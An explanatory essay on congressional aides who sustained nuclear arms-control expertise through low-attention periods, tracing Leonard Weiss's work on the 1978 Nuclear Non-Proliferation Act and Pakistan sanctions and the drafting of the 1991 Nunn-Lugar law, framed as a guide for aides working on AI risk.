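# Congressional staff who kept arms control and climate expertise alive, and what their record suggests for AI risk

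## What congressional staff do when an issue loses attention

Congressional staff work for U.S. senators and representatives. They research policy, draft and negotiate bills, prepare hearings, help oversee federal agencies, and answer mail. Most aides move on within a few years, but a few have spent ten years or more on one subject. Some of these long-serving aides worked on nuclear arms control or climate change, and they kept drafting through periods when the public, the press and most legislators paid little attention to those issues. Much of what they wrote failed. Some of it became law, though later Congresses and presidents undid part of that. Other aides spent careers of similar length opposing treaties and climate bills. Congress now also has a small number of aides and fellows who work on severe harms from AI systems, and the record of the arms control and climate aides is one of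 the few guides to what people in such jobs can achieve.

### Who works for Congress

Personal staff work in one member's office. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003) put the average office at 15 people for a representative and 35 for a senator, based on surveys from 2001 and 2002. About a third of them worked in the district or state. That leaves a representative with roughly ten people in Washington to handle the press, the schedule, the mail and every subject on which the House votes. A legislative assistant in such an office usually covers several subjects and can give each a few hours a week.

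Committee staff work for the majority or the minority of a committee, such as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, and usually specialise in its subjects. Pontius and Bullock put the average staff at 68 for a House committee and 46 for a Senate committee. It is easier to build a long career on a single issue in a committee job, because the committee's jurisdiction stays much the same when its members change.

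Leadership staff work for the Speaker of the House and for the party leaders and their deputies (the whips) in each chamber. They matter mostly for timing, since their employers largely decide which bills reach a vote. There were only about 274 of them in 2000, compared with about 11,692 personal staff and 2,492 committee staff, according to doc.surf's *Congressional staff*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

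The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes reports and confidential memoranda for all members and committees and makes no policy recommendations. Each chamber also has a nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn policy instructions into statutory text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014), the House office had about 50 attorneys, who specialized in both drafting and particular subjects. The House office's charter requires them to stay impartial on policy and to treat communications with members as attorney-client communications.

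### One bill, from instruction to law

Suppose a representative reads that a trucking company lost a shipment of radioactive material, and tells an aide that companies should have to report such losses. The aide first has to find out whether a law already requires it, so they call a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, the agency that licenses the material, and a few people outside government, including the companies that will dislike the idea. The aide then writes a page or two of instructions in plain English and takes them to Legislative Counsel.

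The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Career Opportunities* says the drafting attorney must understand the problem in its factual and legal setting and the solution the member intends. In this case the attorney will want to know which materials the bill covers and above what quantity, who must report, to which agency, within how many hours, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Each answer is a policy choice. The member has probably thought about one or two of them, so the aide proposes the rest and the member approves. This is where an aide's knowledge enters the law most directly, and hardly anyone outside the office sees it.

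Ballou (2020), testifying to Congress as head of the House legislative counsel's office, said that complex drafts can take teams of experienced attorneys months of intensive work and often go through multiple versions. The Congressional Research Service's undated note *Office of Legislative Counsel* explains that the office gives priority to legislation with imminent committee, floor or conference action. A bill on a subject nobody is discussing therefore tends to wait. That delay is tolerable while attention is low, but it is a serious problem if an aide starts only once a crisis has begun.

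Once the text is ready, the aide calls aides in other offices to find cosponsors, preferably some from the other party. The member introduces the bill and the House refers it to the committee with jurisdiction. Most bills stop there, because the committee's chair never takes them up. If the chair does, committee staff take over much of the work. They plan the hearing, choose and prepare witnesses, brief the committee's members and write questions for them to ask. The hearing puts the agency's view and the companies' objections on the public record, where the next aide to work on the subject can find them.

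The markup is the next step, where committee members meet to amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Aides for both parties trade amendments for days beforehand, and much of the bargaining is over by the time members meet. After the vote, committee staff write a report that explains the bill section by section. Agencies and courts sometimes use that report to interpret unclear clauses.

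On the floor, the aide sits near the member who manages the bill, supplies answers during debate and checks the wording of amendments. If the Senate passes a different version, the two chambers must agree on identical text, either by exchanging amendments or through a conference committee of members from both. PolicyRisk's *§281b Functions* (2026), a summary of the statute that governs the House drafting office, lists helping House negotiators prepare the conference report among the office's duties. Staff usually settle the smaller differences and leave the hard ones to members. Negotiators can drop a clause in an afternoon without a recorded vote on it, even if it survived years of argument. The president then signs or vetoes the final text.

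Few bills become law on the first attempt. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by then dies, so a member who still wants the law must reintroduce it. Ballou told Congress that many bills result from years of work by committees and members. An aide's job also continues after enactment. Pontius and Bullock list monitoring how agencies implement laws and run programmes among the duties of professional committee staff.

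### Why attention leaves, and when it returns

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) gave the standard account of why the public loses interest in an issue, and argued that public concern tracks the actual state of a problem rather poorly. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, which is also very confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realize what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them (his example was traffic and smog, which result from the cars people want to keep buying). In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened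 and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is rising. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

During the burst of interest, government may have created new agencies, programmes and policies, which Downs claimed "almost always persist". Aides in the post-problem stage have a statute to oversee and an agency to call, while aides in the pre-problem stage have no statute and often no agency. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a later test of the theory, found that government's organisational activity on an issue peaks during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If so, government creates new agencies and programmes quickly, from the designs available at the time.

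Downs's claim about persistence needs some caution. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the centre of the 1960s "War on Poverty", which still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it three years later with another agency, which closed in 1981, although Head Start, the preschool programme the Office had launched, still runs. Individual programmes may well outlast the agencies that run them. The theory also fits arms control and climate imperfectly. Downs was writing about domestic problems that already harm a minority of people, such as poverty. Nuclear war and future warming had few present victims in the United States for most of the relevant years, which probably made attention even harder to hold.

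Downs had less to say about how an issue turns into a law. Political scientists usually turn to John Kingdon's 1984 book for that. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, reports that Kingdon drew on 247 interviews conducted from 1976 to 1979. He described three streams that run largely independently of one another: problems that people notice, policy proposals that specialists develop and refine, and politics. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) includes elections, interest group advocacy and shifts in public mood in the politics stream. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a policy window, a short period opened by a crisis, an election or a change of leadership.

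Kingdon thought it unrealistic to expect officials to notice a problem, then look for solutions, then choose one. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain, attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to design a solution from scratch, so somebody has to produce the solution in advance. They add that most windows for major change close before anyone manages to use them. Kingdon called the people who try "policy entrepreneurs" and, in a passage that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes, wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He counted congressional staff, academics and career officials among the less visible participants in policy making, and thought they had more influence over which alternatives government considers than over which problems it takes up.

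Sources differ somewhat on how much policy entrepreneurs can do to open a window. Brookings counts their presence as one of the ways windows open. Kingdon also compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", which Power to Persuade reads as meaning that their environment matters more than their own actions. The surfing image seems closer to the truth for aides. An aide can arrange a hearing or feed a story to a reporter, and either may help a little, but neither will end a period of low attention the way the collapse of a foreign government or a change of president can. Aides to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, for instance, wrote their 1991 law on securing Soviet weapons while the Soviet Union was falling apart.

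### What an aide can keep, and what an aide lacks

Draft legislation is the most obvious thing to keep when an issue loses attention. A bill that failed in one Congress can be corrected and reintroduced at the start of the next, so its sponsor's office doesn't have to wait in the drafting queue for a first version when interest returns. Someone has to keep revising the text, because agencies change their names, courts reinterpret terms, and a number that once won over a swing senator may now only provoke the industry.

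Knowledge of past objections is harder to preserve in files. Hearing records contain what opponents said in public, but seldom the compromise a senator's aide suggested privately or the real reason a committee chair let the bill die. An aide who was there can tell a new member which clause defeated the bill last time and which objection was only a bargaining position.

Pontius and Bullock note that professional committee staff also keep in contact with their counterparts in the other chamber, executive branch officials and interest groups. These relationships take years to form, and an aide cannot hand them to a successor like a memorandum. Contacts in the other party are most useful when an issue has lost attention, because no leader is pressing anyone to cooperate and a bill needs supporters in both parties even to get a hearing.

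Aides can also help oversee how agencies carry out existing law. They can read the reports an agency is legally required to send, ask why one is late, draft a letter for the member to sign, request an audit or defend a budget line. None of this needs a new law or much public interest. It may be the most useful work an aide can do during a long lull in attention, because a programme can lose its money or its purpose while few people are watching.

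Other congressional offices also preserve this knowledge. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel has described itself as career-oriented, with unusually low turnover among its lawyers, and the Congressional Research Service has its own specialists. But neither office can take a side. The drafting office helps those who ask and does not advocate any position, so it will not press a member to revive a forgotten bill. It also cannot freely share one member's confidential draft with another.

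Aides have no vote, and they can introduce a bill, offer an amendment or place a hold on a nominee only through a member who agrees to do it. They also have no public mandate, and an aide who gets far ahead of the member's own views is acting without authority and may be fired. Their job security is poor. Members generally set their own employment policies for their personal, committee and leadership offices (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A personal aide's post ends when the member retires or loses an election. A committee aide may have to leave when the chair changes, or when the party loses its majority and the committee's money moves to the other side. *Congressional Staff* (Petersen, 2010) also notes that career ladders in congressional offices are relatively short, which gives even a secure aide a reason to leave. Working on one issue for ten years therefore takes some luck,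 and usually either a long-serving member or a willingness to change employers.

### Why staff influence is hard to prove

Members of Congress have long taken the credit for legislation. The law carries the senator's name, the senator gives the speech, and a discreet aide stays out of the newspapers. Confidentiality at the drafting office hides much of the staff's remaining role. Even complete files might not show whether a bill was the aide's idea or the member's, because an aide who persuaded a reluctant member will often leave the same memorandum as one who wrote up what the member already wanted.

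The accounts that do exist have two problems. Many come from the aides themselves, in memoirs and oral histories recorded decades later, and people tend to overstate the importance of meetings where they spoke. Historians and journalists also look for the staff behind laws that passed. They are unlikely to interview an aide who kept an equally good draft ready for fifteen years and never had a chance to use it, so a collection of famous cases will make patience look more rewarding than it is.

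The fair way to judge these aides' influence is to ask what would probably have happened without them. Without a particular aide, a law might never have passed, or it might have passed two years later, or on the same day with a weaker clause. The last is usually the easiest to check because drafts are dated. If a distinctive provision appears in an aide's draft years before the window and again in the final statute, that is decent evidence of the aide's influence, provided that nobody else was circulating the same idea. Testimony from an aide's opponents counts for more than testimony from friends. It also helps to know whether the member cared about the subject before hiring the aide, whether other offices or the executive branch had a similar text ready, and what became of the law after the aide left. Statistical studies of staff experience can show whether experienced aides make a difference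 on average, but not who was responsible for any one law.

The test also has to apply to failures and to opponents. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present to vote for it, so 34 senators can always block one. An aide who organised the opposition may have changed the outcome, or may only have written speeches for senators who had already decided.

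## Leonard Weiss and nuclear export law, 1976–2008

Leonard Weiss, an applied mathematician, worked on nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) in the Senate from 1976 to 1999, all of that time for John Glenn, a former astronaut and Ohio Democrat. Weiss helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which set the first detailed conditions for American nuclear exports. He also helped write parts of the laws that cut off aid to countries that seek or test a bomb. The fullest account of his career is the Senate Historical Office's *Leonard Weiss*, a set of six interviews with him recorded in 2004 and 2005, so the main source on his influence is Weiss himself.

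### From professor to staff director

Weiss was 41 and a full professor at the University of Maryland when he came to Congress on a one-year fellowship from an engineering society. Friends on the left advised him to work for someone he could influence rather than a left-wing member, who would vote their way without his help. Glenn was a centrist who thought well of nuclear power. He also had a small staff and let Weiss choose what to work on.

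In 1977 Abraham Ribicoff, chair of the committee soon renamed Governmental Affairs, gave Glenn a new subcommittee that covered proliferation. Glenn made Weiss its staff director, and Weiss gave up his professorship the next year. Democrats later lost the Senate majority twice, but Weiss kept a senior committee job both times because Glenn remained the senior Democrat, first on the subcommittee and later on the full committee.

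A policy window was already open when Weiss arrived. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a supposedly civilian programme, and proliferation was by then one of the most visible security problems of the Cold War, according to *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*. The years when Weiss worked on the issue with little attention from others came later, in the 1980s.

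### Passing the 1978 act

An earlier nuclear export bill had failed to pass. Weiss and Connie Evans, an aide to the Illinois Republican Charles Percy, discarded it and wrote a new one, which Glenn and Percy introduced at the start of 1977. Weiss spent that summer negotiating the text with the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the energy department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports. Three Senate committees then had to mark it up. Weiss stayed up until five one morning with an aide to Senator Frank Church, trying to agree on a passage of the committee report about plutonium fuel. They couldn't agree, so they filled the passage with contradictory quotations from senators.

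The most capable opponent was James McClure, an Idaho Republican who strongly favoured nuclear power and had a long list of amendments. Weiss spent about three weeks going through them with McClure's aide. He accepted some, rewrote others and refused the few that would have gutted the bill. McClure still let the bill reach the floor because he expected to fight for those few again in conference with the House.

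Weiss and Evans planned to avoid a House-Senate conference. The House had already passed a bill, so right after the Senate passed the Glenn-Percy bill, its managers asked for unanimous consent to replace the text of the House bill with the Senate's and pass that too. One objection would have stopped them, but McClure was off the floor and nobody else objected. The amended bill went back to the House, which accepted it by unanimous consent. The House sponsors' aides had known of the plan all along. Weiss later heard that a sponsor had assured the industry's main ally in the House that the text closely matched what the House had passed before, which was untrue. President Jimmy Carter signed the act in March 1978.

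Weiss believed that a conference would have produced a much weaker law. That is plausible, given how many clauses McClure still wanted to remove. But the House had passed its own bill almost without opposition and the Carter administration had drafted another, so Congress would probably have enacted some export law in 1978 without Weiss. He and Evans contributed the strictness of the text and the manoeuvre that protected it. Stanford University's *Leonard Weiss*, a staff biography, calls him the act's chief architect. A remark by Richard Kennedy, a nuclear regulator who sided with the industry, is more telling, although it too comes from Weiss. Kennedy told him, as a warning about his career, that people in the business were calling it "the Len Weiss bill". In the 1990s Weiss sought a seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, by his account, the industry's opposition kept him from getting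 one.

### The rule on inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a United Nations body, applies "safeguards" to nuclear plants, which are inspections and record checks meant to detect whether material is being diverted to weapons. Before 1978, a buyer could satisfy the United States by accepting safeguards only on the item it bought. It could run an inspected reactor on American uranium while keeping a second, uninspected plant. Even if the American fuel was never used in a bomb, it would leave more of the country's own uranium available for one.

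The 1978 act closed that gap by requiring "full-scope" safeguards. When an exporter applies for a licence to ship a reactor or its fuel to a country without nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must check whether all of that country's peaceful nuclear facilities are under safeguards, including those unrelated to the sale. (India counts as such a country despite its 1974 test, because American law follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967.) The buyer must also guard the material adequately and get American consent before anyone reprocesses the spent fuel to separate out its plutonium.

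If the buyer fails the safeguards test, the Commission cannot approve the licence. The President can still authorise the export if he finds that refusing it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Under the original act, Congress then had 60 days to overrule him by a vote of both chambers.

The act gave existing customers a grace period. The safeguards test applied only to applications filed after September 1979, 18 months after the act became law, and to any application whose first shipment would leave after March 1980, at 24 months.

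### Tarapur, 1980

India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, ran on American uranium. International inspectors already visited Tarapur, but India kept other nuclear facilities closed to them and refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The House had voted on fuel for the station once before, in 1978, while the grace period was still running. A resolution to block about seven tons of uranium failed 181 to 227, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978).

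Two more licence applications followed, in September 1978 and August 1979, each for about 19 tonnes. Both met the filing deadline, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, but the fuel had still not left when the second deadline passed in March 1980. The Commission voted 5–0 against the shipments because India's grace period had expired, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980). Carter overrode the Commission and authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), his message to Congress of 19 June.

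Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, argued that the sale would keep relations with India cordial and preserve some influence over its nuclear policy. A New York Times report preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* describes his lobbying as intense. Glenn answered that the sale would convince other countries that the United States was not serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. At his urging, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8–7 to recommend blocking the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*, and the House rejected the sale on 18 September by 298 to 98.

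That left the Senate, where more than 20 senators were wavering. Carter telephoned several of them from Air Force One, according to another Times report in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the vote. On 24 September the resolution to block the fuel failed by 46 to 48, as Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948* records. Two senators changing sides would have reversed the result. In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), issued the same day, the White House said the vote would support its talks with India about bringing all of India's nuclear facilities under safeguards, which India has never agreed to do.

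The first big test of the rule ended with the President shipping fuel to a country that plainly didn't meet it. The act did make him do this publicly, against the regulator's unanimous decision and weeks before an election. It also gave Glenn a vote to organise opposition around, which he nearly won. Congress lost this power in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress may not overturn executive decisions with resolutions that never go to the President for signature. Congress amended the export law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so in practice opponents of a sale now need two-thirds of both chambers.

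### Statutory triggers, and how Pakistan got around them

Unlike the export rule, the Symington amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that trade in equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Senator Jacob Javits wanted an exception for countries that accepted safeguards. Weiss thought inspectors could not yet safeguard such equipment, so he pushed for a separate Glenn amendment that penalised trade in reprocessing technology even under safeguards.

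Both amendments are statutory triggers, clauses that require the government to act once a stated event occurs. They suit an expert who expects to be outnumbered later, because the definition of the event already includes the judgement about which purchases are dangerous. The penalty follows years afterwards even if nobody in office remembers the reasoning. A President who wants to avoid the penalty has to get an exception from Congress or maintain that the event never happened.

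In September 1979 American satellites detected a flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion. Weiss was convinced it was a test, probably by Israel. A White House panel proposed another explanation, which he considered far-fetched. He thought officials had several reasons to avoid concluding it was a test, including the penalties American law imposed for nuclear explosions. When CBS sent a crew to interview Weiss, the White House telephoned Glenn, who told Weiss he could not say on camera that a test had taken place. Weiss hedged in the interview because he wanted to keep his job.

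Pakistan's exemption came through Congress. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington amendment. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. Weiss and Glenn thought stopping a Pakistani bomb mattered more, but the Reagan administration asked for a permanent waiver of the Symington and Glenn amendments. Glenn got the waiver limited to six years, with a clause ending the aid if Pakistan exploded a nuclear device, and then voted for it.

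By then the Republicans controlled the Senate. Weiss moved to a converted apartment building with floors too weak for a four-drawer filing cabinet, and at one point he had only one colleague to help with the subcommittee's work. He could no longer call hearings. He wrote letters to agencies, asked Congress's auditors for investigations and drafted speeches for Glenn, who argued unsuccessfully every year against funding the aid to Pakistan. Weiss told the Senate Historical Office that few other senators spoke about proliferation in that period.

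This work sometimes had results. When the State Department wanted a nuclear cooperation agreement with China, it told Glenn that Beijing had given assurances that it would not help other countries get the bomb. Weiss learned from friendly officials that the assurance had been given in a toast at a party. Glenn's office objected, and the administration obtained a written statement. Nuclear trade with China did not begin for roughly another ten years, though intelligence about suspicious Chinese exports also contributed to the delay.

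In 1985 Congress tried a stronger measure against Pakistan. Under the Pressler amendment, named for a South Dakota Republican, Pakistan could receive aid only if the President certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear device. Weiss wrote one of the amendment's two main clauses, although Glenn no longer sat on the committee that handled it.

Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb. According to Weiss, the administration knew by 1988 at the latest that it did, but argued that nobody had proof the bomb was assembled. He pointed out that the United States had long stored its own weapons with the components apart. Pakistan received roughly $5 billion in military assistance during these years. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify. The amendment cut off aid only once Washington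 no longer needed Pakistan's help. It still made a difference, because without it Bush could have let the aid continue without addressing whether Pakistan had the bomb.

Glenn's office could still lose after he returned to the majority in 1987. Glenn opposed a 1988 agreement that gave Japan advance permission to reprocess nuclear fuel of American origin. Weiss expected several days to prepare, but Senate leaders brought the agreement up within the hour, and he wrote Glenn's speech by hand on the floor while a supporter of the agreement was speaking. They lost by about 52 to 30.

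### The tests of 1998

Weiss also hired a successor of sorts, Randy Rydell, a political scientist from the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory who specialised in plutonium policy. The Ohio Public Policy Archives' *Randy Rydell* (2025) records his account of working for Glenn. Rydell wrote a bill that built on the Symington and Glenn amendments and the 1978 act, and it became the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994. Under the new act, a country without recognised nuclear status that tested a device would lose not just aid and arms sales, as before, but also government export credits, American bank loans to its government and American support for its World Bank loans. The President could delay these penalties for 30 days but could not lift them without Congress.

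India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same later that month. President Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on both countries, and the law left him almost no room to decide otherwise. This is an unusually clear example of an aide's draft leading to government action four years later.

Congress began to weaken the sanctions within two months. American wheat farmers stood to lose sales to Pakistan, so in July Congress exempted farm export credits. In October it let the President waive most of the economic penalties for a year, and in 1999 it gave him lasting power to waive the rest. Glenn and Weiss were still working in the Senate when the 1998 changes passed. George W. Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001, when the United States again wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

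Automatic sanctions that the President cannot waive may be easier to enact than to keep. The 1994 act cost American farmers and banks nothing until a country tested a nuclear device. Once two countries did, the costs fell on identifiable voters, and changing the law was the quickest way to relieve them.

### The exemption for India

Congress made its largest exception to the full-scope rule seven years after Glenn and Weiss left the Senate. In 2005 Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade, and the Hyde Act of 2006 let him exempt India from the requirement to put every facility under safeguards. Weiss had retired from the Senate staff and could no longer negotiate amendments or plan a surprise on the floor. He testified before the House International Relations Committee in May 2006 and wrote several articles against the agreement.

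The House approved the final agreement in September 2008 by 298 to 117, and the Senate followed days later. In 1980, 298 representatives had voted to block the Tarapur fuel. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its military ones closed. Supporters said the agreement would bring more of India's programme under scrutiny, while critics expected it to enlarge India's arsenal and start an arms race in South Asia (Fox News, 2015).

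The exemption covers one country, and the 1978 rule still applies to other buyers without nuclear weapons. Other parts of the act had little effect. Weiss had included a programme to help developing countries with energy, mostly from non-nuclear sources, and a plan for an international body to guarantee reactor fuel to countries that built no enrichment or reprocessing plants. Both needed money and a willing administration, and neither got far. When officials proposed a similar fuel guarantee for Iran in the 2000s, Weiss was sure that none of them knew it was already in American law. The act also required the government to seek a veto over European reprocessing of American fuel, but not to obtain one. The government tried half-heartedly, and the Europeans refused. The clauses that lasted were mostly prohibitions, which stay in force until someone acts to remove them.

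### Whether the sanctions deterred anyone

These laws are easy to criticize. India and Pakistan both built the bomb while the laws were in force, and both tested in 1998 knowing roughly what penalties would follow. Critics also doubted that one supplier could achieve much alone. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* describes the worry that strict American controls would send buyers to less careful sellers, and the study *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* reports worldwide controversy over the act because it was unilateral. What happened at Tarapur supports the critics' view. After the fight of 1980, France took over the fuel supply with American agreement, and India never had to open its other plants to inspection.

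One reply is that India and Pakistan are a biased sample. They were willing to accept severe penalties to get the bomb, and the United States penalised them because the threat of sanctions had already failed. A government that depended on American aid or reactor fuel and dropped the idea would not appear on any list of sanctioned countries. That reasoning is sound, but it is hard to credit these statutes with such cases. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in early 1976, months before the Symington amendment became law, which suggests that a determined administration can make the same threat without a statute.

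There is better evidence that the laws hurt countries that developed nuclear weapons. Pakistan lost its American military aid for most of the 1990s, along with fighter aircraft it had already paid for. India spent three years negotiating its return to nuclear trade and accepted inspectors at its civilian reactors as part of the deal, which it probably would not have done if exclusion had done it no harm.

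The export rule also spread. European suppliers at first refused to demand full-scope safeguards because they wanted to sell to countries such as India and Pakistan. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the main supplier countries adopted the requirement, about 13 years after Congress had. Weiss attributes the change to Iraq's cheating. The American rule had been in operation throughout, so the suppliers had a tested standard to copy.

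## The Nunn-Lugar aides, 1991 to today

Leonard Weiss's laws penalised governments for seeking the bomb, whereas the Nunn-Lugar law of December 1991 paid the former Soviet states to secure and destroy weapons they already had. Robert Bell and Richard Combs, aides to Senator Sam Nunn, and Kenneth Myers Jr., an aide to Senator Richard Lugar, drafted the law with a Harvard physicist. Myers's son Kenneth later spent about 14 years on Lugar's staff and then ran the agency that carries out Cooperative Threat Reduction, as the Nunn-Lugar programme is now called.

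### Before the crisis

Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, won his seat in 1972 and joined the Armed Services Committee. In 1974 he toured NATO bases in Europe and found demoralised American soldiers guarding short-range nuclear weapons. Afterwards he took a close interest in how a nuclear war might start without any government intending it. In the 1980s he and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, proposed that Washington and Moscow each open an office to exchange information that could stop an accident or a misread signal from starting a war. The two governments agreed in 1987 to set up these Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year and have mostly exchanged routine messages, such as advance notice of missile launches.

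By early 1990 Nunn chaired the committee and was saying in public that turmoil in the Soviet Union had raised the danger of unauthorised or accidental nuclear use (Newman 2001). Newman's doctoral thesis, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, is the most detailed study of what Congress did with the programme up to 1996. He interviewed Myers Jr. and several other Senate aides, but none would let him quote them by name, so readers often cannot tell whose recollection he is relying on.

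Bell, a former defence analyst at the Congressional Research Service, handled arms control for Nunn's committee. Combs was a retired diplomat who had been second-in-command at the American embassy in Moscow. Myers advised Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had chaired the Foreign Relations Committee in the mid-1980s. The senators also knew outside experts through seminars and Soviet-American exchanges paid for by the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation that had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983.

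### The proposal that failed

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest for three days in a failed coup. Nunn was at a conference in Budapest soon afterwards, and a participant invited him to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the Soviet Union was breaking up while it held nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons, and that thousands of people who knew how to make them might soon go unpaid.

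Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had already proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget to help the Soviet people through the winter. He and Nunn combined their ideas in a proposal that would have paid for the food and medicine Aspin wanted. It would also have covered Nunn's concerns by paying to dismantle weapons, convert arms factories to civilian work and house discharged missile officers.

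Nunn and Aspin tried to add the Soviet aid to the annual defence bill in the House-Senate conference. The Democratic negotiators approved it on party-line votes, but neither chamber had debated it, and other members complained that nobody had consulted them. Foreign aid was also unpopular. The country was in a recession, and on 30 October the House rejected the regular foreign aid bill by 262 to 159. A week later Harris Wofford, a Democrat who told voters that Washington was neglecting problems at home, won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania that Republicans had expected to keep. Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, accused Nunn and Aspin of playing Santa Claus to the Soviet Union. David Bonior, one of Aspin's party leaders in the House, thought Congress should take care of Americans first.

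The White House gave no help. According to Aspin, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had worked on the text, but Cheney publicly called it "foolish". On 13 November Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal because they feared a filibuster against the whole defence bill.

### From the briefing to the vote

Six days later David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, brought three of his grantees to see Nunn and Lugar. One was Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist (no relation to President Carter), who had just finished a study with his colleagues. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* explained how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons worked and how it might fail if the country fell apart, and recommended an American programme to help whatever governments emerged keep the weapons safe. The others were William Perry of Stanford, who was studying the Soviet arms industry, and John Steinbruner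 of the Brookings Institution.

When the meeting ended, Carter stayed behind with Bell, Combs and Myers to draft a bill. The people involved remember some details differently. Soskis sets out their recollections in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), a review of the evidence on what the foundations contributed. Carter and Perry wrote that Hamburg had invited them to Nunn's office, while Combs and the two senators placed the briefing in Lugar's. Carter and Perry also dated the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving.

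On 21 November, Nunn and Lugar hosted a breakfast for 16 senators from both parties, and Carter repeated his briefing. The senators then bargained over their support, and Nunn made Carter promise not to tell anyone what he had heard. The next morning, The Washington Post published an article by Nunn and Lugar.

The new proposal was smaller than Nunn-Aspin and split the money into two amendments, one with $500 million for securing and destroying weapons and the other with $200 million for flying in food and medicine. Its supporters were careful to describe the weapons money as spending on American defence, never as foreign aid. Since the defence bill had already passed, they attached both amendments to an unrelated bill on a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

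The Senate approved the weapons amendment by 86 to 8 on 25 November. When Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, asked whether President George H. W. Bush supported the measure, the Republican leader, Robert Dole, a cosponsor, replied, "We do not yet know." Two Pennsylvanians, the Democrat John Murtha and the Republican Joseph McDade, helped get it through the House on a voice vote. Negotiators on the appropriations committees cut the weapons money to $400 million and the food money to $100 million. Bush signed the law on 12 December, and the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks later.

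### What the aides wrote

The law authorised help to "the Soviet Union, any of its republics or any successor entity". The wording soon mattered, because the Soviet Union dissolved before anyone could spend the money. The help could cover destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons, transporting, storing, disabling and guarding them before their destruction, and safeguards against their spread.

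The act allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $400 million that Congress had already given it for other purposes. This made the bill easier to pass because it did not add to total spending, but every dollar for Russia had to come out of an account that some Pentagon official was already managing.

The hardest bargaining was over the conditions for aid. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, disliked both foreign aid and arms control agreements with Moscow. He wanted the President to certify that each recipient was meeting six conditions before it got any money. A recipient would have to spend its own resources on destroying weapons, forgo military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs and keep material from old warheads out of new ones. It would also have to let the United States verify the destruction, obey all relevant arms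 control agreements and respect human rights, including those of minorities.

The staff kept all six conditions but required the President to certify only that a recipient was "committed to" meeting them. Helms accepted this compromise and became a cosponsor.

Under Helms's version, the programme would probably have failed at the first certification. On 7 November 1991, less than two weeks before the aides started writing, Ronald Lehman, the head of the government's arms control agency, told the Senate that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty that bans biological weapons. Russia inherited most of the Soviet biological weapons programme, so Bush could not honestly have certified that it was obeying every arms control agreement. But he could certify that the new Russian government was committed to obeying them, and he did so on 8 April 1992. Belarus and Ukraine qualified the same day,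 and Kazakhstan qualified in June.

The Pressler amendment had made aid to Pakistan depend on a finding of fact. The Nunn-Lugar aides needed to fund a government that was still breaking some of the rules, so they asked the President to judge its intentions instead. The United States had most reason to pay for guarding weapons in a country whose government did not yet fully control its military, though a critic could fairly call this approach a loophole.

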